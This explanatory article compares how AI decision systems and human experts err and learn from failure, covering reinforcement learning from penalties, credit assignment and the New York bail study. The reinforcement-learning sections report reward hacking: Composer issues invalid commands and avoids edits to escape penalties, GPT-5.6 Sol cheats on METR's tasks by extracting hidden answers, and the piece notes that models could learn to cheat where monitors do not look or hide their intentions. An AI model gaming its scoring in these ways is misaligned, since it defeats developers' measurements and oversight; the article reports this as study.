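# How AI Decision Systems Learn from Failure and How Their Errors Differ from Those of Human Experts

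## What does it mean for AI and expert errors to differ in kind?

A decision system is a trained AI system that makes a decision or recommends one to a person. Hospitals use such systems to read mammograms, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and car companies use them to drive. Experts used to do this work alone, and their professions developed second readings, appeals and checklists to guard against their mistakes. Whether those safeguards also suit AI systems depends partly on whether and how a bad outcome changes the system, and partly on whether the errors that remain resemble an expert's. Many commentators hold that AI errors are different in kind, but that phrase can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

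AI decision systems vary in what they produce and how their errors appear. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every label it knows. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) gives the example of a picture of an umbrella, for which the classifier returns a probability for "umbrella" and for each of the other labels. A mammogram classifier needs only the probability of cancer and a threshold above which the clinic calls the woman back. People choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women, so the mix of errors is partly a human choice. A risk score uses facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier arrests, to estimate the chance of a new arrest, and a judge then reads the estimate. A game program chooses moves, and each game ends in a result that nobody disputes. A driverless car's software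 steers and brakes many times a second, and an error may show only as a collision or a stop in the wrong place. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question can produce two different answers.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) defines a "decision maker" as any living or artificial entity that maps inputs to outputs by some rule. This deliberately broad definition lets a researcher give a radiologist and a program the same cases and score them the same way.

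### Errors, disagreements and error rates

A decision is an error when it conflicts with ground truth, the outcome or reference answer used to score it, whereas a disagreement is a difference between two deciders. If a program flags a scan as cancer and the radiologist does not, one of them is wrong, but it takes a biopsy to find out which, and often none is done. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) makes this distinction among radiologists, reserving "error" for cases where the right answer is beyond dispute and preferring "discrepancy" for the many in which conscientious colleagues reasonably differ. Some judgements can never be checked. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of medical studies, gives the example of a doctor who expects one treatment to work better than another. The patient receives only one of them, so nobody learns what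 the other would have done.

Even where a reference answer exists, it may be unreliable. Researchers have compared classifiers with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, the human error rate was 5.1% in one report and 12% in another, and researchers who later investigated had to ask the American Kennel Club about some of the dogs' breeds. A classifier with an 8% error rate would be worse than humans by the first figure and better by the second.

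An error rate measures how often mistakes occur, while an error pattern includes which cases they fall on, what the wrong answers are, and whether they recur. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 judgements out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990, and ask whose verdict to believe when the two conflict. They resist the obvious choice of the AI, citing Paul Humphreys's story about a man called Roger, who labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such error, most people would doubt that Roger knew what a cube was, whatever his score. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that the argument has less force when only two answers exist, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", because there is little room for such a strange answer. A hospital that preferred the oncologist for this reason would also be accepting 40 more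 wrong judgements in every thousand.

### Four ways in which errors can differ

First, an AI system and an expert can make errors on different cases. If a program and a doctor judge the same 100 scans and each gets 90 right, their error rates are equal, but the number of scans they both get wrong can be anything from zero to ten.

| Errors in common | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
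| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

If the doctor and the program make the same ten errors, the doctor can't catch any of the program's mistakes. When they share none, at least one of them is right on every scan, and a person who always knew which to believe would score 100. Researchers call the gain available from such a pairing complementarity, though it is hard to know which to believe. The five shared errors in the middle row mean that the same scans tend to be hard for both, because two deciders who are each wrong one time in ten would share only about one error in 100 scans if their errors were independent. Raw agreement doesn't reveal this overlap, since accurate deciders agree on most cases anyway. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two deciders who are each 95% accurate must be right together or wrong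 together on at least 90% of cases, even if they never err on the same one. Error consistency subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

Two deciders can also fail on the same case but give different wrong answers. Shown a blurred photograph of a cat, a person may answer "dog" and a program "truck". In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a study of object recognition, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both how much the sets of misclassified images overlap and how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would produce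 a match a third of the time. This kind of difference cannot arise on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

The third difference is how errors repeat. A fixed image classifier that receives the same file twice will normally return the same score, right or wrong. A language model, like a person, may miss a question on one attempt and get it right on the next. But a program used at ten hospitals has the same blind spots at all of them, whereas ten radiologists would each read scans somewhat differently. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running the same language model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market made up of them was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's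 Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though the training data may have contained some of the answers.

When copies of an AI system repeat the same error, one person can be refused everywhere. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, uses the term outcome homogenization for cases where particular people get the bad outcome from every decision-maker. Kim and colleagues simulated this using real CVs and twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of their applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews; when each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Part of that gap is justified, because an applicant who does not fit the job ought to do badly at every firm. Not everyone accepts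 that uniform decisions are worse than varied ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out entirely, and concludes that arguments about people's control over their own prospects can support either side.

Lastly, errors can differ in their causes, and therefore in which changes to the case would remove them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It did very well on new pictures of the same sort but failed when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had linked each category to a location in the picture. Moving the star would correct the network's mistake, while a person who took a star for a moon would need a sharper image. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a mistake a "strange error"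 when the answer would strike people as radically wrong and results from a change to the input that people cannot see or would think irrelevant. In the best-known example, a classifier labeled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99% probability after an engineered change that left it still looking like a panda to anyone.

Differences in cause are the hardest of these to observe, because errors with different causes can look identical. Geirhos and colleagues compare two sorting algorithms that return the same list by different steps. Similarly, a program and a doctor might miss the same ten scans for unrelated reasons, and only altering the scans would reveal this.

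### How human experts err

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a judgement as a measurement with the mind as the instrument. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies their scheme to radiation oncology, splits the error of such a measurement into bias, the average error in one direction, and noise, the unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to be identical:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

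Suppose that oncologists outlining a tumour draw it 3 mm too large on average (the bias), with a scatter of 4 mm (the noise). The mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, so training that removed the bias completely would still leave 16. Noise has two parts, whose squares add up in the same way. Level noise is a steady difference between people, as when one oncologist always draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise is inconsistency over particular cases, including the effects of passing states such as tiredness or hurry. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ.

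Experts also disagree with themselves. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed diagnoses by 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms and then read them again three to nine months later. The median radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. Fingerprint examiners were more consistent. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reported that 72 examiners, retested after about seven months, repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

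A simple model explains much of this. If an expert reaches the right verdict on a case with probability *P*, two independent readings of it will conflict with probability 2*P*(1 − *P*), which is 18% when *P* is 0.9 and 50% when *P* is 0.5. Experts should therefore disagree more often on ambiguous cases, both with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, and Litvinova and colleagues found that they did. The radiologists were also less confident about the cases on which their colleagues disagreed, although they did not know which cases those were. Human inconsistency thus tends to be concentrated in cases where the evidence is thin or mixed.

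Lapses of attention are a different kind of error. Brady puts the everyday error rate in radiology at 3–5% of studies and attributes 60–80% of errors to perception, meaning that the radiologist did not see an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, review experiments on such misses. In one, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, most of them after looking straight at it. In another, 33 of 50 failed to report a large breast mass while searching for nodules. Hults and colleagues warn that many such studies cannot separate true blindness to the unexpected from other reasons for a miss.

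Fatigue is less well supported as an explanation for expert errors than its reputation suggests. A well-known study found that judges granted parole more often in the morning or after a food break, and other studies reported that doctors prescribed more antibiotics later in the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that most of this work looked for patterns after the fact, in data where the order of cases may not have been random. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested them on nurses at a Swedish telephone advice line, where calls are assigned more or less at random. They found no evidence that tired nurses fell back on their habitual answers or rated cases as more urgent. Small effects, or effects specific to other settings, remain possible.

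### The claim of Schneier and Sanders

The best-known statement that AI errors are different in kind is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025). They argue that the difference lies in how weird the mistakes are, not in how many there are or how serious they are. People, they say, err at the edges of what they know. One slip in calculus makes another likely, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. On their account, large language models make mistakes scattered over all topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it is as confident when wrong as when right. Safeguards designed for human error would then check for mistakes in the wrong places. Others have repeated the claim, including the United Nations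 University in an undated post that adds no evidence.

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge some similarities. Small changes in wording affect the answers of both language models and people taking opinion polls, and some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules would also work on a person. But human errors are more varied than their account suggests. The radiologists who doubted themselves on contested mammograms fit it well. A radiologist who never saw the breast mass does not, because nothing prompted any doubt, and Brady remarks that competent radiologists may miss an abnormality without ever realizing it.

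The essay supports its account of AI error with examples rather than counts, and it concerns the models of early 2025. Later evidence on language models can still test its predictions. If mistakes are scattered, a model's error rate should be about the same across topics, and the questions it gets wrong should look no harder than the rest. If mistakes come with no sign of ignorance, a model should express as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

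## How does a failure change an AI system?

Whether an AI system repeats a mistake depends on whether the failure changes the system, which can happen in three ways. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Notes and feedback change a language model's context, the text it works from when it answers. After an incident, developers can also change parts of the system outside the model, such as the threshold at which a scan leads to a recall, the actions the software may take without permission, or how the next round of training scores the model's attempts.

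A system's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. A user who corrects a chatbot may get a better answer in the next line, but the correction disappears with the conversation unless the product saves it as a note and inserts it into later ones. Such notes also rely on the model's existing abilities. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han et al., 2026) observes that putting examples of mistakes into the context helps less with weaker models, which are worse at following instructions and at reasoning. A mammogram classifier that accepts only an image cannot use a note, so it will go on missing the same tumour until developers retrain it. They can also lower the threshold for flagging a scan, which takes effect at once but applies to every other scan too.

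Some companies have shortened the interval between a failure and retraining. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from live use, turns those reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. By the company's own figures, the model's edits then stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Each version's weights still stay fixed while people use it. The feedback is so noisy that the company needs large batches of it to improve the model, so one user's bad experience can hardly change the model on its own.

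### What a penalty does

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that the average reward rises. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, use the simplest version, for questions whose answers a program can check:

maximise J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], where r = +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong

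Here θ stands for the weights, x for a question, y for the model's answer, and E for the average over questions and answers. A model that is right with probability *p* has an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so raising the reward means raising the accuracy, as long as the checker marks the answers correctly.

Suppose that a model gives answer A to some question with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. It computes these probabilities from a score for each answer, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model answers A, which is wrong, and receives −1. REINFORCE, a basic training rule that textbooks such as Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover, then changes every logit:

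change in logit = step size × reward × (*s* − *p*)

where *s* is 1 for the answer that the model gave and 0 for the others. With a step size of 1, A's logit changes by −(1 − 0.6) = −0.4, B's by +0.3 and C's by +0.1. To get the new probabilities, one multiplies each old one by *e* raised to the change, which gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and rescales them to add up to 1.

| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After a penalty for A | After a reward for C instead |
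|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The model has learned only that A is wrong. Of the 0.16 probability that A lost, 0.14 went to B, which the model already favoured over C. If B is the right answer, this step raised the model's accuracy on the question from 30% to 44%. If C is right, accuracy rose from 10% to 12%, and the model is now equally likely to give either wrong answer, A or B.

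The last column of the table shows that a single +1 reward for answering C raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.31. The model has to produce C first, though, which it initially does one time in ten. A labelled example has the same effect without the model having to produce C. When developers train a classifier on scans with biopsy results, the biopsy supplies the right answer whatever the classifier's output. On a yes-or-no question, a penalty also identifies the right answer, since ruling out "no cancer" leaves only "cancer".

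This rule corrects confident errors slowly. The logit of the penalised answer falls by one minus its probability, so if an answer has a probability of 0.99, its logit falls by only 0.01 and its probability stays at about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues, whose update differs slightly from REINFORCE but shares this property, consider it an advantage because wrong answers contain a lot of ordinary grammar that the model should not unlearn. The property is less desirable when the model is confident in the mistake itself.

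A real language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each point in its answer. It computes their probabilities using the same weights for every question, so a penalty on one question also shifts its answers to others.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models learn from penalties alone, which should work badly if a penalty teaches only "not this". They used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. They trained one copy of each model only on its right attempts and another only on its wrong ones, and compared these with copies trained on both by standard methods. They then measured pass@*k*, the share of test problems for which at least one of *k* attempts was right. The table gives the results in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on the much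 harder AIME 2025, an American school competition. PPO is one of the standard methods.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement on a single attempt and did not reduce performance at 256 attempts. Training with rewards alone made the model worse at 256 attempts than it had been before training, because it concentrated the model's probability on solutions it had already found. The AIME results are similar but weaker evidence, because the test has 30 problems and the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two of them.

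Penalties worked because these models already knew a good deal of mathematics. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, and it scored 94.5% on MATH in that mode without further training. Zhu and colleagues trained the model in its ordinary mode, where penalizing wrong attempts alone raised its score to 94.0%. The penalties removed what had kept the model from using its existing ability in that mode. This corresponds to the case in the three-answer example where B is right.

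Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and concluded that the result holds only for some. Their mathematics model improved when trained on only its right or only its wrong attempts, though less than when trained on both. A model that had earlier learned from a stronger model's solutions got worse when trained on either kind alone. A general model trained only on its right attempts began to guess answers without working through the problem. When trained only on its wrong attempts, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. The garbling fits the arithmetic above, because each penalty moves probability from likely tokens to the remaining ones, most of which make no sense in the sentence.

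Tang and colleagues also found that training on right attempts made the model reuse word sequences from its earlier successes and shortened its answers. Training on wrong attempts kept it producing new sequences and lengthened its answers. The best mixture they tried on the mathematics model gave right attempts half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had already cut the weight of right attempts to a tenth. Their model matched PPO when allowed one attempt at each MATH problem, and it solved 96.7% of the problems when allowed 256. Both findings suggest that a model should learn more from its failures than standard training allows, but still needs some successes.

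### Which step was to blame?

The three-answer example has one step, but a real attempt has many and still receives one score. Working out which steps deserve reward or blame is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, puts a typical attempt at about 500 tokens for a simple school problem and up to 30,000 or more for competition mathematics. When a model works as an agent with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, an attempt can run for 10 to 100 turns or more and exceed 100,000 tokens. The common methods give every token in an attempt the same score. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then does dozens of things correctly, the correct actions receive the same penalty as the wrong one.

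This crude method works as well as it does because training compares many attempts. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model try each problem several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. A correct first step that all eight attempts share receives a total of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, while a mistake that appears only in the failures is penalized every time. A good step that happens to appear only in failures is penalized too, and only more attempts can correct this.

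Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that GRPO's learning signal is exactly zero when all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, because there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time, so it learns least from the problems it is worst at. Even when some attempts succeed, a rare correct solution that is missing from the group can lose probability to the common ones that are in it.

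A more direct way to find the faulty step is to go back to the moment before it, take a different action and see whether the result improves. Zhang shows that the average difference between the two results is an unbiased measure of the step's effect, provided one can restore the same starting state and continue under the same conditions. This is often possible with software but not with a patient. The written record alone may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or harmed. Zhang constructs two hypothetical scenarios that produce identical records, although the step raised the chance of success in one and lowered it in the other.

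### Getting more out of a failed attempt

A solution with a slip in its last line and one that was hopeless from the start both receive a score of −1. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that separates them. The method puts the failed attempt back into the model's context, has the model correct it, and scores the corrections as new attempts. Corrections often succeed when the original was nearly right and rarely when it was hopeless, so the scores reflect how far off the original was. The method also includes some correct attempts, with an extra penalty if the model makes one of them wrong.

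Training with corrections raised Qwen3-4B's average score across six mathematics tests from 46.8% to 64.4%, compared with 59.8% for GRPO. Some of that lead comes from extra practice, because the corrections double the number of attempts. When Ren and colleagues gave GRPO 16 attempts per question instead of eight, it reached 61.1%, which leaves a little over three points for the corrections themselves. The training also made the model better at using a failure in its context. In a separate test, the model repaired 75.4% of faulty mathematical solutions, up from 67.6% before training. On common-sense questions, which the training did not cover, it repaired slightly fewer than before.

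Near misses are also useful as examples of what to avoid. Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write solutions that read well but end in a wrong answer. An automatic grader scored one of these solutions 3.34, higher than the 3.21 it gave a correct solution to the same problem. They then trained other models to prefer correct solutions over these wrong ones. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved by an average of 2.03% over seven tests. Ordinary wrong answers, used in the same way, failed to improve at least one of the three models they tried. Developers can also search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them, which is called adversarial training.

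### When the failure signal is wrong

All of this assumes a correct failure signal, meaning a record from which the system or its developer can learn that a decision went wrong. Some failures leave no record, and others leave a misleading one. Training on a misleading record teaches the system to avoid the penalty, whether or not that prevents the failure.

Many checkers are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept it. For example, a program can pass every test and still have bugs that the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, using five sets of problems in programming, logic and mathematics. Nearly all the rejected answers were wrong, but so were 20% to 78% of the accepted ones. Rewarding accepted answers would therefore reinforce many mistakes. Their method, NOPO, penalises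 rejected answers and never rewards accepted ones. It weights each penalty by the share of the model's 16 attempts at the problem that the checker accepted. If the checker rejects all 16, the problem has no effect on training, because the model has produced no better answer to move towards.

Training with NOPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. But GRPO can do better on a single attempt. On one set of programming problems, GRPO solved 37.2% on the first try and NOPO solved 26.9%, barely more than the untrained model's 25.0%. This is a serious limitation for a decision system, because a hospital needs one diagnosis, and 16 candidates are of little use unless someone can tell which is right. NOPO also depends on how many failures the checker notices. On the mathematics problems, where the model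 checked its own solutions, it flagged only about one wrong answer in ten.

A flaw in scoring can change a model's behaviour, as happened with Cursor's model, Composer. Composer often issues commands, for instance to read a file. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid command, so those attempts were never penalised. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Another part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model gains reward, or escapes a penalty, in a way its developers did not intend. The developers fixed both problems by counting invalid commands as failures and rewriting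 the part of the reward that concerned edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to notice with live users than in a simulation, because people complain when their work does not get done. That seems right for a programmer waiting for an edit, but complaints would help less where users can't tell a good decision from a bad one.

Scoring can also affect how capable a system appears to be. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated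 more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

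METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The evaluation does not trace the cheating to anything in the model's training, and METR believes the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often the model cheats.

If the scoring program used in training cannot distinguish a stolen answer from a solved task, it awards +1 for the theft, and the next update makes theft more likely. If developers penalise the cheating that monitors catch, a model can avoid the penalty by cheating where monitors do not check. METR raises this possibility for future models. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and it approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, since penalties there could teach a model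 to hide its intentions.

### How an expert learns from one bad case

A doctor can learn from a single case because she has more information than a score. She may remember that she read the scan in a hurry, or a colleague may show her the shadow that she mistook for a rib. She can then change one habit and keep the rest of her method. This is credit assignment by explanation, and it doesn't require a second attempt. She may still draw the wrong lesson. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, agreed that it becomes reliable only where the environment is regular and people have enough opportunity, including good feedback, to learn its patterns.

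Choudhry and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied how doctors' prescribing changed after one patient had a bad outcome. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. After a patient on warfarin had a serious bleed, the doctors' odds of prescribing it to other patients with the condition fell by 21%, though this result was barely statistically significant. After a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, prescribing did not change significantly. Bleeding is a known risk of a treatment that helps many of these patients, so a single bleed is weak evidence about the next patient. The doctors also appear to have reacted more to harm from prescribing the drug than to harm from not prescribing it.

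Manasvini Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the delivery room*, found a similar pattern among obstetricians. After complications in a vaginal or caesarean birth, a doctor was more likely to use the other method for the next patient. That patient had different needs, so the previous outcome should have had little effect on the choice.

Knowing how a case ended also distorts the search for what went wrong. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended partly on luck. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Hindsight bias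 is the related tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. This complicates Brady's account of radiology, in which most errors involve abnormalities that are visible in retrospect, because a shadow is easier to see after learning where the tumour was.

Training on final scores builds in outcome bias. A sound argument that ends in an arithmetic slip receives the same −1 as a wrong guess, and a lucky guess receives +1. Repetition corrects some of this because luck tends to even out over thousands of attempts, while a doctor who sees only a few serious bleeds in her career has too few cases for that to happen. But repetition cannot correct a fault in the scoring, which pushes every attempt in the same wrong direction.

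## Which failures does the system never learn from?

A system can learn from a failure only if somebody records it, and in many jobs the decision itself determines whether there will be anything to record. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether he would appear for trial only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named this problem, uses bail as its main example. Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. Lenders have them too, because an applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default.

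A system trained on court records receives failure signals about wrong releases but none about wrong detentions. When a judge releases someone who then misses a court date, the absence goes on file, but when she detains someone who would have appeared, the file contains no sign of a mistake.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge detains 50 of them because of something she notices in the courtroom that nobody writes down.

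| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would fail to appear | Failures on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 10 (20%) | 10 |
| Detained | 50 | 30 (60%) | none |
| Both groups | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 out of 50 (20%) |

A model trained on these records estimates a 20% risk for such a file. That is correct for the people this judge releases, but if the court followed the model and released all 100, 40 would fail to appear. A million more cases from the same judge would leave the estimate at 20%. The usual test on cases kept out of training would not expose the error either, because those outcomes are also known only for people she chose to release.

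### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could improve on New York City judges' bail decisions. They used data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, setting aside about a quarter for a final check. Judges released 73.6% of the rest, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk of failing to appear, not the risk of a new crime, which makes their decisions unusually easy to score.

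The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. It considered the defendant's age, current charge and past record, including missed court dates, but not race. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on released defendants, the only ones with outcomes, and then computed a risk for every defendant.

Judges largely agreed with the algorithm about the defendants it rated as low risk, releasing more than 90% of them. They disagreed about the riskiest defendants. The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would fail to appear, yet judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. Selective labels cannot explain this result, because it concerns people whose outcomes are known. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognized it but thought it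 did not justify jail.

### How differences in leniency allow a comparison

To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day, so judges who sit in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same weekday should see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The comparison has four steps:

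1. Take the cases of the most lenient judges. The outcomes of the 82.9% they released are known.
2. Rank those released defendants by the algorithm's estimate of risk, and strike out the riskiest until the release rate falls to that of the second fifth.
3. Count the failures to appear among the people who remain. No outcome is missing, because the lenient judges really did release them all.
4. Compare that count with the failures among the people whom the second fifth released.

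This method is called contraction because it only shrinks a group of defendants whom judges had released. The second most lenient fifth of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9%. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm would have reduced failures to appear by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% by detaining only 2.8 points more than the most lenient fifth. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the algorithm does, all their extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. The stricter judges therefore had a lower threshold for detention and also ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm.

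The argument first assumes that the judges' caseloads are alike. Kleinberg and colleagues found no relation between leniency and defendants' recorded characteristics, but nobody can check the unrecorded ones. The argument also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using unrecorded cues. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their files suggest, and the judges' skill would be mistaken for the algorithm's. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict failures among those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had a special skill, the model would have predicted too few failures, but its predictions were about right.

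Contraction cannot evaluate the release of anyone whom even the lenient judges detained, but replacing the judges' decisions altogether would mean releasing some of these people. To estimate the effect, Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each detained defendant the average outcome of released defendants with similar files, the same step that goes wrong in the example of the 100 identical files. By this estimate, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by about 25% at the same release rate, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing failures to appear.

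They then made the worst possible assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. Failures would still fall by about 14%, or detentions by nearly 19%, which is 58% and 44% of the respective original gains. Much of the benefit comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges released, and their outcomes are on record. All these figures assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, although in practice they often override such tools.

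An algorithm can also look better than a judge by ignoring something the judge cares about, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes. The algorithm trained on court appearances would also have reduced new arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of those detained, compared with 88.9% under the judges, and a version that limited this share kept almost all of the gain. In national data on 151,461 people charged with felonies, the estimated gains were smaller, with either 18.8% fewer failures to appear or new arrests, or 24.5% fewer people in jail. Those records do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison by leniency.

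### Judges who treat noise as signal

To find out why judges ranked defendants less accurately than a program that had less information, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the case file alone. This "predicted judge" was not trained on which defendants appeared in court. It imitates the judges' usual response to a given file and leaves out anything else that influenced them on the day. If the unrecorded cues were useful, the real judges should have done better than the predicted judge.

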